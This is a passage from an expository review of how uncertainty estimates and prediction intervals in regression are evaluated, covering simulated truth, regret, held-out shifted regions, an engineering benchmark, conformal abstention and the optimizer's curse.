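The earlier cubic, with training inputs between −4 and 4, produces the same training data as a function that matches it up to x = 4 and then continues along the tangent. At x = 7, the five-member ensemble's interval ran from 198 to 218, while PI3NN's hypothetical interval with the larger setting ran from 61 to 355. If the observation falls exactly on the true curve, the Winkler scores are as follows.

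| True function beyond x = 4 | True value at x = 7 | Score of 198 to 218 | Score of 61 to 355 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 343 | 5,020 | 294 |
| Tangent | 208 | 20 | 294 |

The wide interval does much better on the cubic but much worse on the tangent. Researchers have often compared methods on the cubic, which favours those that widen their intervals a lot. Testing only on functions that straighten out would favour an ordinary ensemble.

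Researchers can also disagree about what a plot of a toy function shows. The intervals from MaxWEnt-SVD become very wide almost immediately outside the training data, although the wavy curve that generated the data stays within a modest range. De Mathelin and colleagues accept that a reader might call this an overestimate. They call it optimal because they judge the intervals against every function that could have produced the data, and without further assumptions that includes a network that fits the data and then shoots upwards. A narrower interval that still contained the curve would get a better Winkler score, because the score depends only on the function that did generate the data.

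A simulator is more convincing when it represents the system people want to predict. Kurniawan and colleagues compared their networks with quantum-mechanical calculations on stretched and compressed crystals, so they didn't have to guess how the energy curve continues. The result still applies only to the materials and distortions they chose, and a user with another problem has to judge whether its behaviour outside the data is similar.

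### Repeating the whole experiment

Simulated truth also lets researchers generate new training data as often as they like. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, argue that this is necessary because coverage on one test set depends partly on which training set was drawn. They fitted straight lines to 25 points from a truly linear relation and constructed exact 80% prediction intervals. Over 500 repetitions, coverage on the test set still ranged from 58% to 92%.

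The problem is worse for confidence intervals. Suppose the analyst knows that the relation is a line through the origin and estimates only its slope. The confidence band contains the true line everywhere if the interval for the slope contains the true slope, and otherwise misses it everywhere except at the origin. At test inputs away from the origin, coverage in any one experiment is therefore either 0% or 100%, even if the method's band contains the true line in exactly 95% of experiments.

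Sluijterman and colleagues propose fixing a set of test inputs, simulating about 100 training sets and building new intervals from each. At every test input they average the probability that a new observation falls inside the interval. This estimates pointwise coverage, which a single test set can't do. They summarise the result as

average over test inputs of (coverage at the input − nominal level)².

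Errors in opposite directions can't cancel in this sum. One simulation compared Monte Carlo dropout with a bootstrap ensemble, which trains each network on a resampled version of the data. The noise varied with the input, but the ensemble method used a constant noise level. Although the ensemble's average coverage was slightly closer to the nominal 90% than dropout's, its score was 0.011, against 0.0011 for dropout. Those scores correspond to typical errors of about 10 and 3 percentage points at individual inputs.

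Their most relevant experiment placed most of the training data in two clusters, with few points between. On a single test set, dropout's 80% prediction intervals covered 83% of the targets and the bootstrap ensemble's covered 75%. Dropout also had the better log-likelihood. But its confidence intervals narrowed in the sparse region, while the ensemble's widened. Repeating the experiment 100 times confirmed that dropout's confidence intervals were unreliable there. Dropout still did better on the usual test because few test points came from the sparse region and noise made up much of each prediction interval.

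Repeating the simulation doesn't remove the researcher's influence over extrapolation, because every training set comes from the same true function. The procedure averages over different draws of training points, but not over different ways the function might continue. At x = 7, the ensemble's coverage would be close to 0% in every repetition if the cubic were the true function, and close to 100% if the tangent were.

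Basing the simulation on real data doesn't solve this either. Sluijterman and colleagues fitted a random forest to the Boston house-price data and used its predictions as the true function for new simulated prices. This is sensible for the original inputs, which they kept. If someone used the same forest to test extrapolation, the invented function would be flat beyond the last split of each tree, and tree-based intervals would look excellent. They also suggest dividing a very large real data set into one test set and 100 training sets, which avoids an invented function but can test only regions where somebody has already collected data.

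Simulations, however, can separate the errors that uncertainty methods detect from those they miss. Paplhám and colleagues describe work by Jiménez and colleagues (2026), who retrained models on many data sets from a known artificial process. They tested methods that express uncertainty about the predicted distribution itself. These methods captured only part of the models' variance, which is how much the predictions change from one training set to the next, and none of their bias, which is how far the average prediction lies from the truth.

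On the cubic, almost all of the ensemble's error at x = 7 is bias. Its average prediction is 135 too low, so the squared bias is 18,225, about a thousand times the variance of 18. A method that measured the variance perfectly would still give an interval far from the true value.

### Are labels the wrong test?

De Mathelin and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty should not be judged against true labels, even when they are available. Coverage and log-likelihood depend on whether a method gave enough probability to the true label, so an overconfident method can score well if its one guess happens to be right. The researchers argue that a good method should instead identify every label that the training data leave possible.

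De Mathelin and colleagues illustrate this with a camera that counts vehicles on a road. After 17:30, water drops on the lens hide many of the cars. The person who labelled the images counted only the visible cars, so the labels are too low. A deep ensemble gives fairly confident predictions that nearly match the labels, while MaxWEnt gives a very wide range of predictions. The researchers expect the ensemble to score better on coverage or log-likelihood, but they consider MaxWEnt's wide range better because nobody could count the cars accurately from those images.

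In an invented example, 20 cars are on the road but only 12 are visible, so the label is 12. The ensemble's interval runs from 10 to 14 and MaxWEnt's from 5 to 35. Against the label, the ensemble's Winkler score is 4 and MaxWEnt's is 30. Against the actual count of 20, the ensemble's score rises to 244 and MaxWEnt's stays at 30.

The example shows how badly a wrong label can distort a score, but it isn't evidence against testing with correct labels. Whether the label of 12 is correct depends on which quantity the model should predict. If the user wants the actual number of cars, a second camera or a sensor in the road could supply it, and MaxWEnt would then get the better ordinary Winkler score. If the user wants the number of visible cars, 12 is correct and the ensemble's better score is justified.

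They make a stronger, more general point that one label can't show whether a wide interval was justified, because an interval that is too narrow sometimes contains the actual value by luck. But many labels can show this for a given kind of input. If the actual counts on 100 rainy evenings nearly always fell within two cars of the prediction, an interval 30 cars wide would have been unnecessary for that kind of evening, even if the training data had left a wider range of counts possible.

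Without such a check, nobody can show that an interval is wrong. Any width can be defended by allowing more functions, since some function always fits the training data and reaches the upper bound. De Mathelin and colleagues recognise that nobody can list all the hypotheses consistent with the training data to compare a method against, so they mostly use OOD detection as a proxy. That proxy depends only on the order of the uncertainties, so it can't distinguish an interval 30 cars wide from one 300 cars wide.

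A 95% prediction interval is meant to contain the observed value 95% of the time, so testing it requires observed values. A set of everything the data leave possible serves a different purpose and may be useful to an engineer, but it doesn't indicate how often the truth will fall in any part of it.

### Measuring regret

Paplhám and colleagues propose judging epistemic uncertainty by the avoidable part of a model's error. At any input, the model's prediction has an expected loss, such as its average squared error over repeated observations. Even a predictor that knew the true distribution would have some expected loss because of noise. The difference between the two is the regret:

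regret = expected loss of the model − expected loss of the best possible prediction.

Suppose the driver's eight o'clock drives average 15 minutes with a variance of 6.5, and a model predicts 18. The expected squared error is 6.5 + 3² = 15.5. The best possible prediction, 15, has an expected squared error of 6.5, so the regret is 9. Under squared error, regret is always the squared distance between the predicted mean and the true mean.

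Many existing measures of epistemic uncertainty estimate this regret. For a Bayesian model, the variance of the predictions across plausible versions of the model equals the expected regret under the model's posterior. The two models for the driver's five o'clock start predicted 9 and 21 minutes, which gave a mean of 15 and a variance of 36. The actual regret of the mean prediction would be 0 if the true average were 15 minutes, and 144 if it were 27.

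Regret matters for decisions about when to trust a model. Suppose a user can reject some inputs, and wants to accept as many as possible while limiting both the average expected loss and the average regret of those accepted. Call the unavoidable loss from noise A and the regret E. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best rule accepts an input when

(1 − λ) × A + λ × E ≤ τ,

where λ lies between ½ and 1, and both λ and the threshold τ depend on the limits. The theorem requires finite averages and a weighted sum that varies continuously, so that ties have zero probability.

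The proof assigns a nonnegative multiplier to each limit, r for loss and g for regret. Accepting an input adds A + E toward the limit on loss and E toward the limit on regret, so its weighted total is r(A + E) + gE, or rA + (r + g)E. The best rule accepts the inputs whose total is below a fixed threshold. Because g can't be negative, regret always gets at least as much weight as noise. Rescaling the two weights to add up to 1 gives the formula.

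Suppose the model predicts the average eight o'clock drive exactly, so that A is 6.5 and E is 0. At five in the morning there is little traffic, so A is only 1, but the prediction is off by two minutes, so E is 4. A user who cares only about total loss (λ = ½) would reject the eight o'clock drive first, because 6.5 exceeds 5, while a user who cares only about regret (λ = 1) would reject the five o'clock drive first. The order changes at a λ of about 0.58. The formula does not include how rarely the driver leaves at either time.

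### Do the rankings agree?

Measuring regret requires the true distribution of the target at each input, which one label can't provide. Paplhám and colleagues therefore used images that several people had labelled, and treated the spread of their answers as the true distribution. CIFAR-10H has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. The eight DCIC data sets cover subjects such as plankton and trees. APPA-REAL has several people's guesses of each photographed person's age.

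On each data set, they ranked at least fourteen uncertainty methods by how well each method's epistemic estimate ordered inputs by regret. They then compared that ranking with the methods' rankings on three other tasks: OOD detection; active learning, in which a method chooses the inputs to label next, as in Foong and colleagues' ship-propulsion test; and selective prediction, in which a method rejects the inputs where it expects the largest total loss. The table gives rank correlations with the regret ranking, and its second column shows how well the regret rankings agreed across repeated training runs.

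| Data | Repeated training | OOD detection | Active learning | Selective prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.93 | 0.18 near, 0.04 far | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| DCIC (median) | 0.71 | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.81 |
| APPA-REAL | 0.92 | 0.64 near, 0.47 far | −0.08 | 0.92 |

"Near" unfamiliar images resemble the training images more than "far" ones do. The DCIC medians leave out three data sets on which the regret ranking changed too much between training runs.

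On most of the data, how well a method detected OOD inputs was a poor guide to how well it ordered regret. DDU, the best detector on average across the DCIC data sets, came fourteenth out of fifteen on regret. The two rankings agreed better for ages, the data closest to ordinary regression, but the agreement was far from complete. PostNet ordered regret best there but came twelfth out of fourteen at detecting the near images. A method can also order regret well and still predict badly. PostNet had the largest average error in predicting age, at 8.3 years, compared with 5.8 to 6.8 years for the others.

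Success at active learning, which seems a more practical test than OOD detection, is weak evidence that a method estimates the size of its errors accurately. On the DCIC data, choosing images by their true regret did little or no better than choosing at random, and a standard score computed from the same network did better in 79 of 81 comparisons. A label is valuable if it improves predictions across many inputs, and an image with a large error may be too unusual to do that.

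Selective prediction agreed with regret much more closely, because inputs with high regret also tended to have high total loss. This is encouraging because evaluating selective prediction needs only ordinary test data with one label per input. But the agreement fails when noise accounts for most of the loss. On one DCIC data set of tree images, regret made up only 23% of the loss and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.25.

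The theorem suggests that separate estimates of noise and regret could help, because a user could then weight them as needed, but in practice they added little. On every data set except one with unstable rankings, the best combination was typically only 3% to 9% closer to the optimum than a method's best single estimate, even with weights chosen on the test data. Paplhám and colleagues point out that most of these data sets can't show much benefit, because total loss and regret rank the inputs so similarly.

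### From classifiers to intervals

The definition of regret and the theorem apply to any non-negative loss, so they can be used for regression. However, squared-error regret doesn't measure the quality of an interval. The driver's three earlier intervals (12.5 to 17.5, 10 to 20 and 5 to 25 minutes) are all centred on the true average of 15, so they all have zero squared-error regret, although only one has the right width.

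Using the Winkler score as the loss would fix this. The best interval has an average score of 11.9, so the regret is 10.8 for the narrow interval and 8.1 for the wide one. The experiments by Paplhám and colleagues used losses for classes, probabilities and predicted ages, so their rankings don't measure the quality of a method's 95% intervals.

Those rankings also ignore scale, as the AUROC does, but an interval method has to get the width of its intervals right as well as the order of the inputs. If a method ordered all inputs perfectly by regret, dividing its uncertainty by ten would leave its rank unchanged but sharply reduce its coverage.

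More importantly for extrapolation, they measured regret only on ordinary test images, because the drawings and dolls had no correct age to compare predictions with. The weak correlations show that good OOD detectors are often poor at ranking predictions by error on familiar inputs, but the same detectors might still do this well among unfamiliar inputs that have true values.

Paplhám and colleagues measure regret against the best possible prediction, not the best that the model's own class of functions can produce. This suits unfamiliar inputs well, because regret then includes errors that every member of an ensemble shares. Jürgens and colleagues judge evidential networks against the spread of many retrained networks, a standard that leaves those errors out.

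Repeated labels are much harder to get for most regression problems. Fifty people can guess the age of the same face, but their guesses reflect how old the person looks, not their true age. A power plant produces one output in a given hour of a heatwave, and nobody can run that hour again. An engineer can sometimes collect one true value for each of many similar hot hours, which is enough to estimate average coverage for the group but not the regret at any one of them.

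## Do intervals cover the truth when labelled data are held back?

An engineer can test a power plant model's intervals on unfamiliar inputs by leaving last summer's hottest hours out of training, then comparing the model's intervals for those hours with the recorded outputs. The held-back hours stand in for a future record heatwave, when the plant's output hasn't been measured yet. The engineer can then calculate actual coverage and Winkler scores without inventing a true function.

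The result depends on which data the engineer holds back. The usual random split holds back scattered points with training points all around them, so it barely tests extrapolation. *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2020), an early large study of coverage in neural networks, used ordinary splits for all nine of its regression data sets. Even on these splits, 95% intervals from ensembles of 40 networks covered only 39% to 92% of the true values, depending on the data set. One reason is that the intervals included only the spread of the networks' predictions and left out the noise in the data.

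They tested shifted inputs only on image classifiers, which return a set of possible labels instead of an interval. When they rotated handwritten digits, one Bayesian method's average set grew from 1.5 labels to 4.9, but its coverage still fell from almost 100% to 71%.

### Hidden regions in image data

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) applied the test to regression in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* They collected eight data sets in which a network predicts a number, such as the area of a skin lesion, from a small image, and made four extra versions of the synthetic ones. They adjusted every method's 90% intervals to cover the true number for exactly 90% of validation images from the same source as the training images. The hidden test images usually came from elsewhere, such as another hospital or continent.

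On the two data sets without a shift, the intervals from all five standard methods covered almost exactly 90% of the true values. In one shifted version, the training images showed between 50 and 150 cells and the test images between 1 and 200, and an ensemble's coverage fell to 59%. If the test counts were spread evenly, about half of the test images had a number of cells within the training range. If the ensemble covered 90% of that half, it covered about 28% of the other half.

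No method reached 90% coverage on any of the six real data sets. Coverage was between 82% and 89% on the two with the mildest shifts, but most methods reached only 55% to 70% on tissue images from a different hospital.

Gustafsson and colleagues also let a network abstain on images whose internal features were rare in the training data. On the shifted cell images, this raised coverage from 54% to 89%, and the network made predictions for 54% of the images. On a real data set of heart volumes, the network rejected 29% of the images, but coverage rose only from 73% to 75%. Those figures imply that its intervals would have covered about 68% of the rejected images, so those images were barely harder than the ones it kept. Testing only on synthetic shifts would therefore have made the method look more reliable than it was. The researchers could not fully explain why it worked on synthetic images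 but not on real ones.

### An engineering benchmark with three grades of shift

The October 2026 benchmark by Lawal and colleagues is the most thorough of these tests for ordinary tables of measurements. It compares 12 methods on seven public data sets, at a nominal level of 95%. The last column below shows how much the typical error grew in the hidden region, taken as the median across the 11 methods that never abstain.

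| Target | Training data | Hidden data | Growth in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | Up to 28 days old | Older | 3.6 times |
| Heating load of buildings | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% | 5.6 times |
| Power plant output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% | 1.4 times |
| Yacht resistance | Froude number up to 0.35 | Above 0.35 | 70 times |
| Wear of a ship's turbine | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots | 14 times |
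| Remaining life of jet engines | One type of fault | A second type added | 1.4 times |
| Carbon monoxide in street air | Before December 2004 | From December 2004 | 2 times |

(The Froude number measures a boat's speed relative to its length.) The first five are extrapolations and the last two are conditional shifts.

These hidden regions are the hard shift. For comparison, Lawal and colleagues tested each method with no shift, using a random split of the training region, and with a soft shift. In the usual soft shift, a record's chance of entering the training data falls as the shift variable rises. The chance is 82% for a record one standard deviation below the variable's average and 18% for a record one standard deviation above it.

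They tuned every method on training data only, as an engineer would have to before using it. For each method, they tried several settings on part of the training data, kept the one with the best Winkler score on the rest, and refitted the model. They repeated everything with five random seeds. The table gives the average coverage over the seven data sets. The last column gives the average interval width under hard shift as a share of the target's full range.

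| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst group | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Mean-field Bayesian network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |
| NGBoost | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 0.26 |
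| Boosted quantile trees | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 0.25 |
| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 0.27 |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 |
| CQR | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Weighted CQR (answered points only) | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% | 0.36 |

With no shift, the four conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of true values on every data set. Under hard shift, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an interval. Weighted CQR's coverage seems much better, but it abstained on most of the hidden points.

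The soft shift lowered coverage only slightly on average, but it affected some groups more than others. Most methods covered 5 to 10 percentage points less in their worst group than overall. In the concrete, yacht and ship's turbine data, the groups are bands of the shift variable, so the worst group is one part of that variable's range. Lawal and colleagues report that it was the part furthest from the training data.

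Under hard shift, coverage depended more on the type of shift than on the method. It averaged 46% on the five extrapolation data sets, ranging from 0% to 100%, and 81% on the two with conditional shift, which is harder to detect. On the air-quality data, coverage dropped in December and stayed low through March. In each of those months, a Gaussian process covered 69% to 74% of hourly readings and CQR covered 86% to 93%. Both had covered at least 93% of held-out readings from before December, so testing the sensor in the autumn would not have revealed the problem.

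Intervals mostly lost coverage where predictions became less accurate. Across the 77 combinations of method and data set, growth in the typical error had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the loss of coverage. Lawal and colleagues therefore suggest watching the errors on the first few labelled cases after deployment, which takes fewer cases than measuring coverage.

No method had the best Winkler score on more than two of the benchmark's seven data sets. A Friedman test, which checks whether methods' ranks differ by more than chance would explain, found no systematic difference (p = 0.63), but with so few data sets it could easily miss a real one. A method can also score best and still be too unreliable to use. On the yacht data, the conformal Gaussian process had the best score, but its intervals covered only 32% of the true values.

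### Frozen, too wide or too narrow

Lawal and colleagues identify three causes of failure. The first is that tree-based predictions and intervals stay constant beyond the training range. On the heating data, boosted quantile trees, NGBoost and the quantile forest each covered 2% of the hidden buildings. Conformal calibration raised coverage only to 3% for split conformal and 4% for CQR. On the yacht data, every tree-based method had 0% coverage.

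Gaussian processes have the opposite problem. On the ship's turbine, the intervals from one with a squared exponential kernel covered every hidden value, but they were on average twice as wide as the target's full range. Without any model, an interval from the lowest to the highest target value in the whole data set would also have covered every hidden value, at half that width.

The best kernel differs between problems. Tuning replaced the squared exponential kernel with a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions. On the turbine data, this cut coverage from 100% to 80% and interval width from 1.99 to 1.39 times the target range. On the heating data, a similar change raised coverage from 8% to 48%.

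The deep ensemble's intervals were usually wider where its errors were larger, but they covered only 60% of the hidden values. If the errors in a data set are bell-shaped and centred on the predictions, 95% intervals that cover 60% are too narrow by a factor of about 2.3. Multiplying every width by 2.3 would then raise coverage to 95% and keep the intervals in the same order from narrowest to widest. However, 60% is an average over seven very different data sets, so each would need its own factor, and the direct way to find it is to use labels from the hidden region. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a factor learned from training data would work.

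Rescaling helps tree-based methods less. Split conformal gives every input the same interval width, so its widths can't indicate where errors are large. For the two tree-based quantile methods, the median rank correlation between width and error was only 0.22 to 0.23.

### What does abstention achieve?

Weighted CQR is CQR with the weighting described earlier. The table shows how often it abstained and how well its intervals covered the remaining points.

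| Target | Soft shift: abstained | Soft shift: coverage | Hard shift: abstained | Hard shift: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 26% | 95% | 97% | 67% |
| Heating load | 54% | 94% | 100% | – |
| Power plant output | 0% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht resistance | 76% | 90% | 100% | – |
| Turbine wear | 0% | 94% | 100% | – |
| Jet engine life | 1% | 96% | 37% | 97% |
| Carbon monoxide | 0% | 97% | 68% | 95% |

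Under hard shift the method abstained on 85% of points on average, but the results on the concrete data show that abstention isn't a reliable safeguard. There it abstained on all but about eight specimens per run, and its intervals covered 67% of those, though eight are too few to measure coverage precisely. It should have abstained on these too, because every test specimen was more than 28 days old and no calibration specimen was, so the correct weight was always infinite. The classifier that estimates the weights must have set them too low for some specimens.

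The effective sample size would not have revealed this mistake. On concrete it was 60 under hard shift, compared with 38 under soft shift, where the method abstained much less. The measure uses only the weights of the calibration cases, so it can be high even when the new input is far outside the data.

Under soft shift, the method abstained mostly because its effective samples were small, not because its weights were badly estimated. Lawal and colleagues could check this on six data sets because they had designed the shift and so knew the correct weights. These are proportional to exp(1.5z), where z is the number of standard deviations above the average, so an input two standard deviations above the average counts about 20 times as much as an average one. With the exact weights, the method abstained on 28% of points and coverage was 94%, compared with 26% and 95% with estimated weights.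 The method needed more calibration data at the end of the range where most new cases lay.

On the same six data sets, ordinary CQR's intervals covered the true value 91% of the time overall and 83% in its worst group, while weighted CQR's covered it 95% and 92% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours weighted CQR, because it could skip the points with the least calibration data nearby, while ordinary CQR had to produce an interval for every point.

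### Tuning on familiar data

Lawal and colleagues also ran every method with its default settings, to see whether improvements found on training data carried over to test data. They compared the change in Winkler score on the tuning data with the change on the test data, across eight methods, seven data sets and five seeds. The rank correlation between the two changes was 0.33 with no shift and 0.40 under soft shift, but only 0.04 under hard shift. Tuned models beat the defaults in 59% of cases with no shift, 58% under soft shift and 49% under hard shift.

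The average effect under hard shift was close to zero because large gains and losses cancelled out. For the conformal Gaussian process, switching to the tuned kernel made the Winkler score 60% better on the heating data and 419% worse on the turbine data. This supports the earlier argument that familiar data can't determine the settings that control widening. An engineer who expects to extrapolate would learn more from comparing the intervals of several kernels than from trusting the kernel with the best validation score.

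### Steel, molecules and the source of the calibration data

*SteelAgent* used CQR to produce intervals for steel strength at a nominal level of 90%. Their coverage depended on which data the researchers held back.

| Hidden data | Coverage | Mean width (megapascals) |
|---|---|---|
| Random records | 91.0% | 378 |
| Whole grades of steel | 83.1% | 357 |
| Whole families of steel | 76.1% | 385 |
| Whole data sources | 37.6% | 412 |

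The widths barely changed, but a gradient-boosting model's typical error grew from 114 to 277 megapascals between the first test and the last. A new source can differ in many ways, including how people measured the steel, so the drop to 37.6% doesn't show which difference caused it.

Prediction intervals can cover too few values on unfamiliar inputs because they were calibrated on familiar ones. Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, tested this with a model that predicts lipophilicity, which is how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. They held back molecules whose scaffold, or core ring structure, did not appear in the training data, then changed only the calibration set. When the calibration molecules had scaffolds from the training data, the 90% intervals covered 84.1% of the held-back values. When the calibration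 set was 428 molecules with other new scaffolds, the intervals were 15% wider and covered 90.4%.

Conformal theory predicts the second result, because Srivastava and Kassetty divided the new molecules at random between calibration and testing. The result also shows that the model itself needed little change. But the method required labels from the new region, so chemists would have had to measure those 428 molecules first.

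The intervals were also widest in the wrong places. Their width was more closely related to the scatter among similar training molecules (rank correlation 0.31) than to how new a molecule was (0.18), but the errors were more closely related to how new it was (0.22) than to the scatter (0.16).

Held-back data can also come from a later period. In *Budget-Constrained Compound Library Prioritization with Risk Awareness and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), 90% split conformal intervals contained the true value for 78% of 274,541 later records. This method gives every interval the same width, so the intervals could not widen for the later data.

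Intervals can have good coverage in a hidden region even when the predictions aren't useful. *SPARC* (2026), a study of models for discovering materials, reports 90% intervals that covered all 56 hidden records of catalyst activity. The model's squared error on those records was almost nine times that of predicting their average every time. The intervals were wide enough to cover the true values despite these errors, which makes them safe but of little help to a chemist choosing which catalyst to make.

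### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models are a newer kind of neural network, trained in advance on many tables. Given labelled rows from a new table, they predict the missing targets without further training. In *TabReliBench*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested seven interval-producing models of this kind on 81 regression data sets. The models' 90% intervals generally covered close to 90% of the true values without added calibration, and were narrower than those of older methods. But the researchers split each data set into halves at random, so they didn't hide any region of the inputs from the models.

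*TabularMath* (2026) tests these models outside the training range, on tables generated from maths problems, but it scores point predictions rather than intervals. The best model, TabPFN v2.5, had a median R² of 0.999 on random splits and 0.76 outside the range, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. It was the only one of nine tabular methods with a positive median outside the range, which is a real advantage over tree ensembles. Still, good coverage on random splits and fairly good predictions outside the range don't show that the intervals widen enough there. In the engineering benchmark, ordinary deep ensembles also covered well without a shift, but their coverage fell to 60% with one.

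### How many trials is one hidden region?

The 78% coverage figure is precise for the later period in which it was measured. It comes from 274,541 records, and if these were independent, chance would move it by only about 0.2 percentage points. It is a much weaker guide to coverage in the next period, because all the records reflect one set of changes in what chemists were making and measuring.

*SteelAgent* measures this problem in a simulation. Each run generated 1,636 observations in 12 groups and fitted a linear model. When the researchers hid random observations, coverage averaged 90.6%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across 20 runs. When they hid two random groups, it averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.5 points. Two groups contain about 270 observations, so if the observations were independent, the standard deviation would be only about 3 points. Nearly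 all the variation came from differences between runs, such as which groups were hidden.

More observations in the same two groups would not reduce that variation. Estimating average coverage to within about 10 percentage points would take around 32 runs, each with new hidden groups. A researcher who hides one region of a single real data set has only one run, which is too few to estimate average coverage that precisely.

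Real data show similar variation. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) held out molecular scaffolds in ten different ways for a classification task. Coverage of the rarer class ranged from 38% to 80% across these splits, so testing on only one could have produced either figure.

The engineering benchmark is better because it has seven hidden regions from unrelated problems, but seven is still few. The conformal Gaussian process averaged 75% coverage under hard shift, with a standard deviation of about 26 points across the data sets. Even if the seven were a random sample of engineering problems, the average over all such problems could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 100%. The five random seeds don't narrow this range, because they repeat the computation on the same hidden regions. Lawal and colleagues likewise note that their significance tests show the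 drops are consistent on these data sets, not that they extend to others.

Some studies now count regions or problems instead of points. *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (2026), which tests methods that search for a formula to fit the data, reports the share of problems on which 90% intervals cover at least 88% of the shifted test points, so a method can't score well through one large, easy problem. *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds 1,375 hidden-data tasks from six materials data sets, many of them by hiding a cluster of similar materials. These tasks would be enough to measure how coverage varies from region to region, but the paper reports the size of the errors and of the uncertainty, not interval coverage.

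Leaving out several regions in turn can also be a weak test. *Prediction of lattice thermal conductivity of half-Heusler compounds by machine learning* (2026) tests its 90% intervals by leaving out one chemical cluster at a time, and they cover 36 of 39 compounds. The paper calls this test weak. Each interval's width comes from the errors on the other clusters, so coverage will be close to 90% unless one cluster's errors are very different from the rest. The least familiar chemical families, those with at most one measured compound, were too small to test.

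### Will the next region be like the hidden one?

Researchers can hold back only data they already have. The hottest quarter of a power plant's recorded hours is a fair stand-in for a slightly hotter summer, but perhaps not for a heatwave that forces the plant to run differently. Similarly, in drug discovery, *Beyond Scaffold Splits* (2026) describes holding back scaffolds as a good way to keep near-copies of training molecules out of the test, but not as a complete model of how chemists will use the predictions.

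How similar a region looks to the training regions is a poor guide to coverage. Gustafsson and colleagues trained networks to measure building area in aerial images of Austin and Chicago, then tested them on images of Vienna, a county in Washington State and a rural part of Austria. They expected the rural part of Austria to be the hardest, but coverage showed no clear trend across the three places.

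The choice of hidden region can also bias the result. For most of their data sets, Tan and colleagues chose the number of clusters in one of their splits to make the prediction errors as large as possible. This is useful for finding weaknesses, but the average result then describes regions harder than those an engineer will typically meet. A researcher could just as easily make coverage look good by choosing mild regions.

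A hidden region also stops being a fair test once someone uses it to choose a method. If an engineer tries ten kernels and keeps the one whose intervals cover 95% of the hottest hours, that figure is partly a result of the search, and only a second hidden region could show whether the choice works elsewhere. In the engineering benchmark, an engineer who picked the squared exponential kernel for its 100% coverage on the turbine data would have had 8% coverage on the heating data.

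The best an engineer can usually do is hold back several regions that differ from the training data in the way future cases are likely to. The target can still change faster beyond the last region tested, as it does with the cubic. A yacht designer with data only up to a Froude number of 0.35 could hold back the fastest of those runs, find that the intervals cover them well, and still get intervals that miss every value at higher speeds.

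## What happens when an optimiser seeks out unfamiliar inputs?

In the tests described so far, inputs were unfamiliar because of the weather, the date or the way a researcher split the data. Engineers also use models to search, for example by predicting the strength of thousands of concrete mixes and casting only the one with the highest prediction. Such a search favours mixes whose strength the model overestimates, and the largest overestimates are often for mixes far from the training data.

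Suppose the engineer has a familiar mix, A, whose true and predicted strengths are both 50 megapascals, and 100 unfamiliar mixes that all have a true strength of 30. The model's errors average zero on both kinds of mix, but their standard deviation is 2 on familiar mixes and 10 on unfamiliar ones. The highest of the 100 unfamiliar predictions will typically be about 25 too high, so the best-looking unfamiliar mix, B, has a predicted strength of 55.

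| Mix | Prediction | Lower bound, correct spread | Lower bound, spread of 2 for both | True strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (familiar) | 50 | 46 | 46 | 50 |
| B (unfamiliar) | 55 | 35 | 51 | 30 |

Ranking by prediction selects B, the weaker mix. Ranking by the lower bound of a 95% interval selects A if B's interval is wide enough to reflect the model's real errors on unfamiliar mixes. If B's interval is as narrow as A's, ranking by the lower bound still selects B.

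Selection also makes intervals with the correct spread less reliable. They contain the true strength of 95% of unfamiliar mixes, but that of the mix with the highest prediction only about 8% of the time. The interval contains that mix's true strength only if none of the 100 predictions is more than 19.6 too high, which has probability 0.975¹⁰⁰. B's interval misses in this way, because its lower bound of 35 is above its true strength, but the bound is still low enough for the engineer to choose correctly. Smith and Winkler named this bias the optimizer's curse in 2006, and *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) discusses it under that name.

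Good accuracy on past data doesn't prevent the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a straight-line model has an arbitrarily small average error on past treatments, yet the treatment it recommends is worth nothing. This happens even though the past treatments were assigned at random and the analysis used separate data for fitting and evaluation. The error is concentrated at the end of the range, where the model's optimum lies.

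*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows how a search can lead to designs that an engineer can't evaluate. One of its programs searched for aircraft wings using a fast learned model, then ran a slow physics simulation of the 32 wings with the highest predicted scores. The simulation gave a valid score for 0%, 26% and 37% of those wings at low, medium and high load. A failed simulation leaves the engineer without evidence that a wing is good, though it doesn't prove that the wing is bad. Classifiers trained to predict these failures can also become unreliable on the inputs that a search selects. Their AUROCs, where 0.5 is guessing, were 0.65 to 0.71 on existing wings and 0.41 to 0.75 on wings proposed by the search programs.

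### Penalties in offline reinforcement learning

The lower-bound rule ranks options by

predicted value − λ × estimated uncertainty.

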